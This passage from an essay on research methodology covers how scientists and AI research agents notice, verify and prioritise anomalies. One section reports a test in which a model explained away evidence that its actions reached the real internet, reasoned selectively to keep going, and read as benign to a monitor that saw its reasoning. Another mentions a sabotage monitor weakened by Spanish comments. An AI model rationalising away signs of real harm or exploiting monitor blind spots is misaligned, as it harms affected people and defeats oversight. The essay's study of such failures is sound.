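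Three scientists and 13 anomalies are a small basis for any general claim. The measure is also partly circular, because Trickett and colleagues classified a feature as an anomaly if, for instance, a scientist called it odd, and someone who calls a thing odd is likely to keep talking about it. The size of the effect also depends on how the recordings are divided. *That's Odd! How Scientists Respond to Anomalous Data*, an earlier analysis of the same sessions by Trickett, Trafton and colleagues, started a new episode whenever the scientists' attention shifted rather than whenever they opened a new image. By that method, the physicist made 3.0 further remarks about each anomaly and 1.25 about each expected feature, a smaller difference in the same direction.

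These results are compatible with the gorilla experiment because the counts from the recordings include only anomalies that the scientists noticed. Trickett and colleagues measured what experts do after they notice something odd, while Yanai and Lercher measured whether students noticed it at all. The astronomers also had a broad question, how gas moves through the galaxy, and pursued it by looking at pictures, whereas the students had narrow questions that they could answer without looking at a picture.

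The recordings also contain the best support for Felin and colleagues' view. One astronomer wondered why there was no hydrogen in the northern part of the ring, and the physicist noticed that a peak he expected was missing and enlarged the scale to look for it. People can notice that something is missing only if they expect it to be there. An agent that looks at its data without a hypothesis might therefore find a gorilla, but it would need a list of what ought to be there to find a missing peak.

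### The ozone readings that software set aside

When software processes the data first, an anomaly may never reach a person. The usual example is the ozone hole. In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen steeply. NASA had been measuring ozone by satellite since 1978, and people were surprised that it had not reported the loss first. According to a popular story, NASA's software had thrown the low readings away as errors.

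The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim heard this story more than once and asked NASA whether it was true. Pukelsheim (1990), in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, prints the answer from Richard McPeters, the head of its ozone processing team. McPeters called the story a myth and traced it to a colleague who had answered a question on a television program without having been involved in the processing at the time. The software never discarded readings, McPeters wrote, but it did flag any below 180 Dobson units as possible errors. (A hundred units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimeter thick at standard temperature and pressure.)

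The limit had a technical reason, which Bhartia and McPeters (2018) explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. The software converted measurements of ultraviolet light into amounts of ozone using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. Their totals ranged from 200 to 650 units, so the software could not reliably process a reading far outside that range. Also, no one had reliably measured ozone below 180 units before 1983.

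The team was about nine months behind, so it processed the October 1983 readings in mid-1984. The number of flags jumped. The team first suspected a fault in the satellite, which was well past its design lifetime, but ruled that out. It then compared the readings with those from a trusted ground station at the South Pole, which had reported a normal 300 units. That figure was wrong because the station's instrument had been set to the wrong wavelengths, but nobody at NASA knew that. In October 1984 new readings from the South Pole agreed with the satellite, and in December the team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference.

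McPeters and Bhartia were defending their own team, but the summary supports them, since they submitted it five months before Farman's paper appeared. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt, who also works for NASA, had often repeated the popular story before he checked it in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017). He concludes that the story is mostly true but wrong to suggest that nobody at NASA had noticed. He blames the delay on poor communication. For example, the Halley Bay readings were not in the international archive, and when Shanklin wrote to NASA about them in October 1983, his letter went to a center that did not run the satellite instruments.

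Farman was less forgiving. In an interview quoted in a reader comment on Schmidt's article, he recalled that the software had flagged about 70% of one October's data without anyone looking at it, though he agreed that NASA had kept the data. The summary shows that somebody had looked by December 1984, but it doesn't confirm Bhartia and McPeters's claim that the team reacted within hours.

Because the software had only flagged the low readings, not deleted them, the NASA team could extend the standard profiles downward, process the readings again, and map the hole. But flagging helps only if somebody reviews the flagged readings.

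A stricter design would stop the processing until a person had looked at the outliers. Nobody could do this for every flag, because the instrument made about 50 million measurements a year, and flagging one in a thousand would produce 50,000 flags. Requiring a person to look when the *rate* of flags changes is more practical. Random faults should be scattered, whereas these flags were concentrated over one continent in one season. Farman suggested a short monthly message giving the amount of data set aside.

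A fixed limit also misses a slow change that stays within it. Ozone over Antarctica had been falling for several years, but the satellite readings did not drop below the 180-unit limit until October 1983. Farman's team found the decline by comparing each October with earlier ones.

A research agent faces the same choice whenever it writes code to clean data. Suppose its script drops any answer that the grading software can't interpret. If the script drops 2% of answers in most conditions but 30% in one, the remaining answers may look normal, and the anomaly will be among the dropped ones. The script should save the dropped answers and report their share for each condition. If that share jumps in one condition, the script should withhold the result until the agent or a person has read a sample of the dropped answers.

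### Evidence that a model explained away

An agent may also look at the evidence and misread it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of cybersecurity tests in which models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, came across plenty of evidence of this but kept describing its surroundings as simulated. For example, after finding a number of real internet domains, it remarked on how elaborate the simulation was.

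Anthropic then showed separate copies of the model each piece of output without the history that led up to it, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly said so for about 1% of them. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and had not raised the question for the other 27%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Anthropic asked the copies directly, and a direct question prompts people and models to consider something they might have overlooked. But that explains only the 27% for which the model hadn't raised the question, because it did take a view on the 72%, usually the opposite of the copies' view.

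A second model, which Anthropic uses for internal research, did test whether the internet was real but still concluded it was dealing with a sealed replica. It read 31% of the evidence from that stage as signs of a real system, while a separate copy of the model read 66% that way. When Anthropic replayed this stage, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

A series of judgments that each look reasonable can produce this error. Suppose a model begins 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each output is twice as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. After one output, the model should still be 98% sure of the simulation, so it can reasonably explain that output away. After ten independent outputs, the odds have shifted by a factor of 1,024 (2¹⁰), and the model should be about 91% sure that its surroundings are real. If it returns to 99% before judging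 each new output, it will never reach that conclusion. In practice the outputs are not independent, since one very good simulation could account for many of them, but the model should still let the evidence accumulate.

Anthropic thinks the models also engaged in biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence selectively to justify carrying on. Mythos 5 admitted that it might be causing real harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. It acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers shortly after it committed to a plan, but in about 15% by its 250th action. Anthropic had said in July that the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September it said that it should not have made such strong claims about their beliefs from their statements alone.

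Anthropic did not find a single cause. One possibility is that models train largely in simulated environments and so lean toward assuming a situation is simulated when they are unsure. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, averaged about 1.7 and 1.6, compared with about 4 for Mythos 5.

The separate copies suggest a safeguard for research agents. A fresh copy of the model can read the raw results without the project's history, and any disagreement with the first agent's reading becomes an anomaly to investigate. The fresh copy should not see the first agent's reasoning, which can be persuasive. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, built on a Claude model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about half when it saw only the instructions, actions and results. With the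 internal research model, however, the monitor caught the problem only because the model eventually wrote down what it had noticed. It is therefore safer to also run a second check that includes the reasoning.

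## Telling a discovery from an experimental error

A researcher who has noticed an anomaly still has to find out whether it is an artifact. To see how scientists do this, Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues analyzed recordings of 12 weekly meetings at three leading molecular biology laboratories (*Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, 2004). The scientists studied how genes control replication in bacteria, parasites and viruses. They discussed 417 results from 165 experiments, and more than half (223) conflicted with their predictions.

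The scientists at first blamed the method for 196 of these 223 anomalies (88%), suspecting, for example, that they had incubated a sample at the wrong temperature, and offered a theoretical explanation for only the other 27. They followed up 154 by running the same experiment again, modifying the method or using similar controls in other experiments, and 84 recurred. They then offered theoretical explanations for 51 of the 84 (61%) and still blamed the method for 33.

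Interviews after the meetings suggest that the scientists blamed the method first because they knew how often experiments go wrong. This is a good reason, because if nine odd results out of ten come from mistakes, a laboratory that revised its theory after each one would usually do so needlessly. But the recordings show which explanations the scientists offered, not which were correct, and some of the 69 anomalies they did not follow up may have been real.

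People without a laboratory method to blame behave similarly. Fugelsang and colleagues showed 32 students invented data on patients who took a red or a blue pill, and asked how likely it was that the red pill made people happy. When the students had read a plausible account of how the pill might work, strong data raised their ratings by 2.0 points more than weak data did, on a five-point scale. When they had read that no such mechanism existed, the difference was only 1.3 points. The theory's influence on how they used the data faded as they saw more patients, and was no longer statistically significant after 40 patients.

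The biologists scrutinized expected results less and usually moved straight on to the next experiment. An error that produces the predicted result can therefore go unnoticed for a long time. A research agent could reduce this risk by checking a random sample of its expected results as thoroughly as it checks unexpected ones.

### What each further test is worth

Suppose that 10% of a laboratory's odd results are real and the rest are artifacts. A scientist repeats each experiment without changing anything. A real effect appears again 90% of the time, and an artifact 30% of the time. The scientist then tests whatever is left by a different method, which a real effect again passes 90% of the time but an artifact only 10% of the time. Of 100 odd results, these remain at each stage:

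| Stage | Real effects | Artifacts | Chance that a remaining result is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| After a successful repeat | 9 | 27 | 25% |
| After a changed method as well | 8.1 | 2.7 | 75% |

A result that has been successfully repeated is still more likely to be an artifact than a discovery, so the biologists who kept blaming the method for 33 replicated anomalies may have been right to do so. Getting the same result with a changed method is much stronger evidence. On its own, it would raise the chance that the result is a discovery from 10% to 50%.

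The scientist could instead repeat the original experiment a second time. If artifacts recurred at random, another success would raise the chance that the effect is real from 25% to 50%. However, an artifact that has recurred once probably has a lasting cause, such as a contaminated reagent. If all 27 remaining artifacts have lasting causes, they will all recur, and the chance after a second success will be 23%, slightly lower than before. This is why scientists want to see an effect with different equipment. It is also why physicists stopped believing Joseph Weber's repeated detections of gravitational waves after other groups' detectors failed to find any.

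Repeating an experiment is still a sensible first step because it usually takes little time or money, and in this example it eliminates 63 of the 90 artifacts before the scientist tries anything more elaborate. But the two tests together also eliminate about two of the ten real effects, so a scientist with a strong reason to believe in an effect might test it again after one failure.

The percentages in the example are invented, and the three laboratories probably had different ones. In the example, 36% of odd results reappear when the experiment is repeated, whereas 55% of the anomalies the biologists followed up reappeared. Either more than a tenth of those anomalies were real, or artifacts recurred more than 30% of the time. The biologists may also have chosen to follow up the most promising anomalies.

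### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011 a team of physicists reported that neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, were traveling faster than light. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was sending a beam of them to OPERA, a detector 730 kilometers away under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Light would cover that distance in about 2.4 milliseconds. In *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) measured the neutrinos arriving 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) before light would have, a lead of about 18 meters.

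The team had checked for many possible errors. Surveyors measured the distance to within 20 centimeters, which light travels in less than a nanosecond, and their instruments were precise enough to detect a 7-centimeter shift in the site from a 2009 earthquake. The German national metrology institute used a portable device to confirm that the clocks at CERN and Gran Sasso agreed to within a few nanoseconds. The physicists also analyzed the data blind so that their expectations could not influence the result.

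The result was also very unlikely to be a statistical fluke. With 16,111 neutrinos, the statistical uncertainty was 6.9 nanoseconds. The team put the systematic uncertainty, its allowance for errors in the instruments and procedure, at 7.4 nanoseconds. The two combine to about 10.1 nanoseconds (the square root of the sum of their squares). The 60.7-nanosecond discrepancy is six times that, or six sigma. If errors follow a bell curve, a discrepancy that large happens by chance about twice in a billion tries.

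But six sigma covers only the errors the team had allowed for. An optical fiber 8.3 kilometers long carried the time from a GPS receiver on the surface to OPERA's clock underground. The team had measured the delay in this fiber in 2006 and 2007, before it collected the neutrino data, and had allowed an uncertainty of one nanosecond. In December 2011 the team measured the delay again and found that it had grown by 73 nanoseconds. By mid-February the team had traced the change to a badly connected cable. The bad connection let less light through, so the electrical signal rose more slowly and took longer to trigger the clock. This made the clock run behind, so it recorded too early a time for each neutrino.

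Collecting more neutrinos would not have helped, because that reduces only the statistical uncertainty. Even a six-sigma result may well be an error if earlier evidence makes the discovery very improbable, as it did here. Neutrinos from a supernova observed in 1987 had matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, while OPERA's appeared to exceed it by 25 parts in a million. The supernova neutrinos had much less energy, so a speed that rose with energy might have reconciled the two results, but OPERA found no clear sign of this in its own data. Suppose a physicist had given one chance in a million that the neutrinos really were this fast, and one chance in a hundred that such a complicated timing system contained an error this large. Both possibilities explain the data equally well, so after seeing the result the physicist should still have considered an error 10,000 times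 more likely.

Adam and colleagues did not claim a discovery or offer a theoretical interpretation, and they said they would keep looking for unknown systematic errors. Their original beam pulses lasted 10.5 microseconds, so the team could not tell when any one neutrino had set out and had to compare the overall pattern of departures with the pattern of arrivals. In October and November 2011 they repeated the measurement with pulses of about 3 nanoseconds, which let them time each neutrino individually. Twenty neutrinos were enough to show the same early arrival.

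This test ruled out a mistake in the statistical analysis, but it used the same clock and fiber, so it could not have revealed the real fault. Getting the same result with a different method is strong evidence only if the new method changes the part that is wrong. Since nobody knows in advance which part that is, it helps to list everything the two methods have in common.

Other detectors under the mountain had separate timing equipment. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, timed neutrinos from the same beam and found no sign that they were faster than light. *Time-Shift in the OPERA set-up* (2012) describes a more independent check, which needed neither the beam nor the distance to CERN. It used 306 muons, particles produced by cosmic rays, that had passed through both OPERA and a neighboring detector called LVD. Compared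 with LVD's clock, OPERA's had been off between August 2008 and December 2011 by about as much as the neutrinos were early. Both detectors had been recording such muons since 2007, so a rough version of this check would have been possible before the announcement.

The team also found a second fault, an oscillator that ran slightly off its specified frequency. In February 2012 Physics Today's *CERN issues statement about OPERA neutrino result* (2012) reported that one of the two suspected faults would have made the neutrinos look too fast and the other too slow. With both corrected, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, well within the uncertainty. In June, according to an update to CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2011), OPERA and three other experiments at Gran Sasso all reported speeds consistent with that of light. If the two faults had canceled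 out, the neutrinos would have seemed to arrive on time, and probably nobody would have measured the fiber again.

When an experiment on a language model is repeated, both runs often share the software that grades the answers. Suppose an agent finds that a model becomes more deceptive after training on harmless text. Repeating the experiment with a new random seed tests whether the result was a fluke, but if the grader scores a change in writing style as deception, it will do so again. Using a different grader, or having a person read some of the answers, is more informative than another run with the same grader. The agent should also test the grader on answers known to be honest or deceptive at the time of the experiment, rather than rely on an old calibration.

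### How agents respond to contrary evidence

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues examined whether agents do this kind of checking. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight areas, such as identifying the ions in a solution, working out a molecule's structure and running a molecular simulation. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in two scaffolds. ReAct has the model write out its reasoning between actions, and the other scaffold only lets it call tools.

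To study the reasoning, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, label the steps in a sample of the ReAct runs. It marked where the agent stated a hypothesis, tested it, gathered evidence, made a judgment, changed its mind or committed to an answer, and then marked how these steps were connected. In a check of 25 runs, two human annotators agreed with each other on 92.6% of labels, and the model's agreement with the humans was 95.7%.

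In 68% of the labeled runs, the agent gathered some evidence and then ignored it. In 53%, it made a claim that it never tested. In 26%, it revised a belief because evidence had refuted it. It ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in only 7% of runs.

These figures are easy to misread. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* explains that the 68% refers to runs, 619 in all, in which the agent ignored evidence at least once. The rate was highest, at 82%, in tasks that mainly required carrying out a known procedure, where some of the ignored output may not have mattered, and was 60% in tasks that required testing hypotheses. The 26% is a share of all the runs, including any in which the agent's first idea was right and nothing refuted it. Ríos-García and colleagues also did not label human scientists' work in the same way. The biologists dropped 31%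 of their anomalies without following them up, but that can't be compared with the agents' rates because it is a share of results rather than of runs.

In the study's analysis of which runs succeeded, the model's reasoning ability, measured with separate test questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, and the choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5%. This is good evidence that switching between two simple scaffolds makes little difference, but neither scaffold required the agent to repeat a measurement or say what would change its mind. Giving agents part of the record of an earlier successful run helped with the harder tasks only when the record was nearly complete. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and according to Science News it is not yet known how models trained specifically to reason would do. The results are therefore more useful for learning what can go wrong than for estimating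 how often it does in the agents of late 2026.

A scaffold designed to make an agent track its beliefs may have a larger effect. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, describe one called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent enters each hypothesis in a permanent log with a probability that it is true. It can change the probability only by attaching evidence that passes a validation check. It can declare a hypothesis supported only once the probability reaches 0.8, and refuted only once it falls to 0.2. The agent must shelve any hypothesis it cannot test further and give a reason.

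Takahara and Mizoguchi tried this on questions about which crystal structures a particular simulation model favors and why. In one case the agent gave a textbook-plausible explanation a probability of 0.50, then lowered it to 0.14 after testing. It proposed a refined version at 0.58, which fell to 0.18, and both refutations redirected the search. They also compared the protocol with an ordinary planning agent, running each three times on GPT-5.5. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. With the protocol, evidence led directly to a change of belief 78% of the time.

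An agent with a tool for recording changes of belief will naturally record more of them, and the comparison measures how the agents spent their steps, not whose conclusions were more accurate. The agent also chose its own probabilities. It never reversed its view of a hypothesis it had first rated above 0.7. Those hypotheses may have been good or, as Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge, the agent may not have tested them hard enough.

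Still, the log addresses a weakness seen in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, where models explained away one sign after another that they were on the real internet. A model that has to start from its last recorded probability cannot return to its original confidence before judging each new sign without recording the change. The log would be more useful for catching artifacts if the agent had to enter "the grader is wrong" or "the clock is late" as separate hypotheses, each with a probability and a test.

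### Right answers with wrong explanations

An agent can also find a real effect and explain it wrongly. In *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, an ICML workshop paper, Eulig (2026) gave agents a simulated light detector buried in ice. Muons and electrons produce flashes of light as they pass, and the agents had to find out whether the light's arrival times could be used to distinguish the two particles. One good measure is the share of the light that arrives within a nanosecond of the first photon. This share is higher for muons.

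Five agents running Claude Opus 4.6 received only the question, and none found a sound measure based on timing. Three calculated the share of light that arrived in the first fifth or quarter of each flash. When the particle passed 10 meters from the detector, this share averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, so it separated them well. The agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst, but the opposite is true. An electron flash contained about eight times as many photons, and a few late ones stretched its total duration, so most of the light fell into the first quarter of that time. At 25 meters, where both kinds of flash contained only about four photons, the difference disappeared.

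Eulig found a correct result with a wrong explanation in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with two Gemini 2.5 models. The abstract on the conference's website gives the Gemini figure as 4 of 8. The classification depends on one person's judgment. Eulig acknowledges that so few runs in a single simulation show that the failure occurs, but not how common it is.

An agent that rejects a false claim it was given may still check its own claims less carefully. Eulig gave five agents background information that included a false claim about electrons. All five tested the claim and rejected it, but one of them then chose a poor measure and defended it with statements that its own tables contradicted.

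Eulig's remedy is to use the agent's explanation to predict what will happen under conditions that the agent did not use to support it, and then run the simulation under those conditions. For example, if electrons always produce a sharper burst, they should do so at other distances too. This check would have caught four of the seven wrong explanations. Catching the other three required recalculating the results with the good measure, which a researcher would not have when studying something new. Eulig also designed both checks after classifying the runs, so they have not yet been shown to work on new cases. An explanation that passes the prediction check may still be wrong, but the check requires at most one more run of the simulation.

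Instructions alone had mixed effects. When Eulig told agents to plan their plots, vary them and ask what could be wrong, none of the five Claude runs defended a wrong explanation, but both Gemini runs did. Most of the Claude agents still missed the good measure because they looked at the light in windows of 5 nanoseconds or more, but the difference shows up best in windows of about 1 nanosecond.

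### When the accepted answer is wrong

The performance of more recent models is a reason to be slower to blame the agent for an unexpected result. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which an expert in the right specialty could do in about a day. GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web access and code execution, got 49 of them right, for less than $3 each on average.

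The model's score was lower at first. When Chandra and colleagues looked into several answers they had marked wrong and consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. After the physicists corrected these errors, the model's answer turned out to be right in every case.

These disagreements were anomalies, and the researchers initially blamed the method, in this case the model. That was a reasonable guess when models made far more mistakes than experts, but it becomes a bad one as models improve. If an expert's solutions are wrong 6% of the time and a model's 2%, and they rarely get the same problem wrong, the expert is at fault in about three disagreements out of four. Checking only the disagreements also misses any problem where the expert and the model made the same mistake.

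This is consistent with the evidence that agents handle conflicting results badly. GPT-6 Astra had not seen the physicists' solutions, so it did not have to notice an error in them or defend its answer against an authority. It calculated correctly, and people investigated the discrepancy. Each problem was also well defined, with a single answer that the researchers could check. Without web access, the model got three more problems wrong, and it wrongly dismissed two of them as unsolvable. An agent that reported a flaw in the question whenever it judged a problem unsolvable would sometimes be wrong.

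A research team can handle such disagreements much as physicists handled the neutrinos, by getting a third answer from a method that shares as little as possible with the first two. A second copy of the same model is a weak choice because it may repeat the first copy's mistake. The team should also record which side was wrong each time, because that record gives a better starting probability for the next disagreement than the 10% in the example above.

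## Choosing which anomalies deserve effort

Checking an anomaly properly can take months, and every field has more anomalies than its researchers can check. The molecular biologists in the previous section dropped almost a third of theirs, but they followed up many others that they had first blamed on the method. It is often sensible to investigate an effect without believing in it, as they did.

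### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between choosing which of several competing theories to treat as true, or at least as the best available (the context of acceptance), and choosing which to work on (the context of pursuit). The choices can differ, and Laudan thought a scientist could reasonably work on two theories that contradict each other. Fischer's *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* recounts this distinction and applies it to experiments, including proposed particle colliders. It applies just as well to following up an anomaly.

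People often confuse whether a theory is justified with whether it is worth pursuing. In the debate over string theory, some critics accuse string theorists of betraying the scientific method, while some defenders want a broader conception of that method. According to Cabrera, both sides confuse the two questions.

Laudan's own rule was to pursue the approach that is currently solving problems fastest, even if a rival has solved more in total. The rule is little help with a new idea, which has had no time to solve anything. *What Should We Do in Science?*, an essay on which ideas are worth pursuing, makes the more general point that a new research program can't have much success before somebody develops it. Laudan offered his rule as a sufficient reason for pursuit, not a necessary one, and Laurie Anne Whitt doubted that it was even sufficient.

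*Rationally warranted promise* lists several other criteria that later philosophers proposed. Whitt asked whether an idea is conceptually viable and suggests new experiments. Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer asked whether it could become part of a coherent body of knowledge. Other philosophers treat pursuit as an economic decision, and ask how much scientists could learn, how likely they are to learn it, and what resources the work would take. On this view, testability matters because scientists would learn little from pursuing an idea that nobody can test. Fit with available methods also matters, since a laboratory that already owns the right instrument needs fewer resources to investigate the idea.

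The main disagreement is over how much weight to give the merits of an idea against the time and effort needed to test it. Suppose one idea is far-fetched but takes an afternoon to test, and another is elegant but takes ten years. A philosopher who looks for coherence will favor the elegant one. Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote about the economy of research in the nineteenth century, would have tested the far-fetched one first, because if it were wrong he would lose only an afternoon. The economic view is more useful for anomalies, because they seldom come with a theory whose elegance can be judged. But it depends on estimates of gain that may be little better than guesses, and a scientist may need criteria such as coherence and elegance to make them. *Rationally warranted promise* therefore combines the two approaches in a "virtue-economic" account.

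### Uranus and Mercury

The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier pursued two similar anomalies with different results. The first was in the motion of Uranus. Alexis Bouvard published tables of the planet's motion in 1821, but he could not fit one orbit to both the recent observations and older ones by astronomers who had mistaken the planet for a star. He blamed the older observations and left them out. Within a few years, Uranus was also departing from the positions predicted by his new tables.

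Bouvard came to suspect that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. Other astronomers wondered whether a comet had struck Uranus, or whether gravity worked slightly differently so far from the sun. Le Verrier assumed there was a planet, calculated where it must be, and wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin observatory. Galle found Neptune within one degree of the predicted place on the night he received the letter in September 1846.

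Mercury's orbit is an ellipse, and its perihelion, the point nearest the sun, slowly moves around the sun. The pull of the other planets explains most of this movement. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that the perihelion was advancing about 38 arcseconds per century more than that pull could explain, and Simon Newcomb later corrected the figure to 43. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, so the excess alone would take about three million years to carry the perihelion once around the sun.

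Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time between Mercury and the sun. Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor and amateur astronomer, then wrote to say he had seen a small object cross the sun's face that March. Le Verrier visited him in December, believed him, and on January 2, 1860, announced the discovery of a planet, which he called Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, and several claimed to have seen it, but nobody could confirm a sighting. In November 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the missing 43 arcseconds without an extra planet.

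Le Verrier could not have known from the two anomalies alone that one needed a planet and the other a new theory of gravity. Both were small discrepancies that remained after he accounted for the pull of every known planet, and both persisted through many observations. Extra matter or a change in the law of gravity could have explained either one. If anything, his success with Neptune made Vulcan more believable.

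The anomalies did differ in how much they revealed about where to look. Uranus had run ahead of its expected position and then fallen behind, and the timing of this change helped astronomers locate Neptune. Mercury's excess was a steady drift that many combinations of mass and distance could produce, so astronomers could not use it to work out where to point a telescope. Le Verrier also recognized that a single planet heavy enough to cause the drift should already have been seen during eclipses, so he considered a swarm of small bodies instead. The lack of sightings was evidence against one large planet and a warning that the search might be long, but it was not evidence against Newton's law, because a swarm could have caused the same drift.

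Another orbital anomaly turned out to be an artifact. Early in the twentieth century Percival Lowell attributed small remaining discrepancies, mainly in the orbit of Uranus, to a planet beyond Neptune. The discovery of Pluto in 1930 seemed to prove him right. But in 1978 astronomers discovered a moon of Pluto, which let them calculate Pluto's mass, and it was far too small to cause the discrepancies. In 1993 Myles Standish showed that the discrepancies disappear if the calculation uses the more accurate mass for Neptune obtained from the Voyager 2 spacecraft.

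By Laudan's distinction between pursuing a hypothesis and accepting it, Le Verrier was right to pursue both Neptune and Vulcan. Extra matter was a reasonable explanation each time, and astronomers could look for it with telescopes they already had. His mistake was to accept Vulcan based on one amateur's sighting.

### Why Thomas came back to the rabbits

Scientists also choose between pursuing an anomaly and doing other work. Barber and Fox's interviews with Thomas and Kellner about their floppy-eared rabbits show how much this choice matters. Thomas followed up the ears and Kellner did not, but Thomas had also given up at first.

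When Thomas first saw the ears collapse, he examined thin slices of them under a microscope and found nothing wrong. Like most of his colleagues, he thought cartilage was inert and rather dull. He was making progress on another problem and had used up all the rabbits he could afford, so he dropped the matter.

Kellner was studying damage to heart muscle. He looked for a change in the ear muscles and did not consider that the cartilage might be responsible. The same injections damaged the heart and interfered with blood clotting, and he pursued those effects instead. His laboratory kept using the ears as a quick test of whether a batch of papain was potent.

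Several years later, when his other experiments had stalled, Thomas injected some rabbits to show the effect to small groups of medical students he was teaching. This time he also cut slices from the ears of normal rabbits and compared the two sets. No slice looked damaged on its own, so he could see the loss of cartilage matrix only by comparison.

Barber and Fox relied on the two men's memories, and Thomas already knew the outcome when he gave his account. Still, the accounts give little reason to think that Kellner chose badly. He had three unexplained effects and pursued two, and nobody knows what he would have given up by studying the ears instead. Thomas returned to the problem because he had time and happened to see the effect again. A researcher can plan for such a return by keeping a list of dropped anomalies, with the reason for dropping each, and rereading it when the main project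 stalls or a new method becomes available.

### What a pilot study is worth

As an example of the economic view, suppose an anomaly has a 5% chance of being real, would be worth 100 units if it were, and would take effort worth 8 units to investigate fully. Investigating it would return 5 units on average (5% of 100), for an average loss of 3, so a researcher who stopped at this calculation would ignore the anomaly.

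Now suppose a pilot study costs 1 unit, and that every real effect passes it but only 10% of artifacts do. The researcher runs the pilot first and investigates fully only if the anomaly passes. For 1,000 such anomalies, the two plans compare like this:

| | Investigate all fully | Pilot first |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot studies | none | 1,000, costing 1,000 |
| Full investigations | 1,000, costing 8,000 | 145, costing 1,160 |
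| Real effects found | 50, worth 5,000 | 50, worth 5,000 |
| Net result | −3,000 | +2,840 |
| Average per anomaly | −3 | about +2.8 |

The 145 full investigations cover the 50 real effects and 95 of the 950 artifacts. An anomaly that passes the pilot has about a 34% chance of being real, which easily justifies the 8 units a full investigation takes. Without a pilot, a full investigation is worthwhile only if the chance of a real effect is above 8%. Running a pilot first lowers that threshold to about 2%.

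The pilot could miss half of the real effects and the plan would still gain about 0.5 units per anomaly. But the pilot has to stop most of the artifacts. If it let half of them through, the plan would lose 0.2 units per anomaly, even if the pilot caught every real effect. Simply repeating the experiment may therefore be a poor pilot when artifacts tend to recur.

Thomas's first look at the ears was a pilot that missed a real effect because he had no normal ear to compare with the injected one. Adding one would have taken very little effort. Before dropping an anomaly because a pilot found nothing, a researcher should ask whether the pilot could have detected the effect at all.

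A positive average also doesn't justify going ahead when time is short. Under the pilot plan, a researcher spends 2.16 units per anomaly to gain 2.84, or about 1.3 units for each unit spent. A researcher whose main project gains more than that per unit should stay with it, as Thomas did at first.

Even a good policy for choosing anomalies often produces nothing for a long time. If each anomaly has a 5% chance of being real, a researcher who tests 20 of them has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of finding that none is. A manager who judges researchers, or agents, by whether their last few anomalies produced results will discourage them from following a good policy.

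The value of 100 is the hardest number to estimate. In alignment research, it helps to ask what decision the effect would change if it were real. Suppose an agent is testing a monitor, a model that watches other models for sabotage. The agent finds that the monitor misses more sabotage when the code comments are in Spanish, and that the monitor's average response time varies from day to day. The Spanish result could change whether the team relies on the monitor, but the variation in response time probably wouldn't. A suitable pilot for the Spanish result would be to translate the comments in 20 of the missed cases into English and see whether the monitor then catches the sabotage.

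### An agent that looks for abnormal samples

One laboratory has an agent that works only on anomalies. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that mix and heat powders in a nitrogen-filled chamber, because the materials react with moisture in the air. The laboratory was looking for lithium chlorides with a crystal structure called spinel that conduct lithium ions well, for use in solid batteries. It made 352 samples in 53 days at the end of 2025. People designed the first 77 and another 12 later, and agents running on GPT-5 designed the other 263.

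The abnormality-detection agent reads the results so far and flags samples that contain an unexpected crystalline phase (a material with a different structure) or whose conductivity is far from that of chemically similar samples. For each flagged sample, the agent proposes a hypothesis and an experiment to test it. It can change the recipe or the heating temperature. Other agents look for trends across many samples and use them to propose new combinations of metals.

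The agent proposes a follow-up for each anomaly it detects, so it mostly chooses which anomalies to pursue when it decides what to flag. This is reasonable when follow-ups need few resources. Heating takes 21 hours on average, but two furnaces hold up to six samples each, so a follow-up takes up one of twelve places, much like a pilot experiment.

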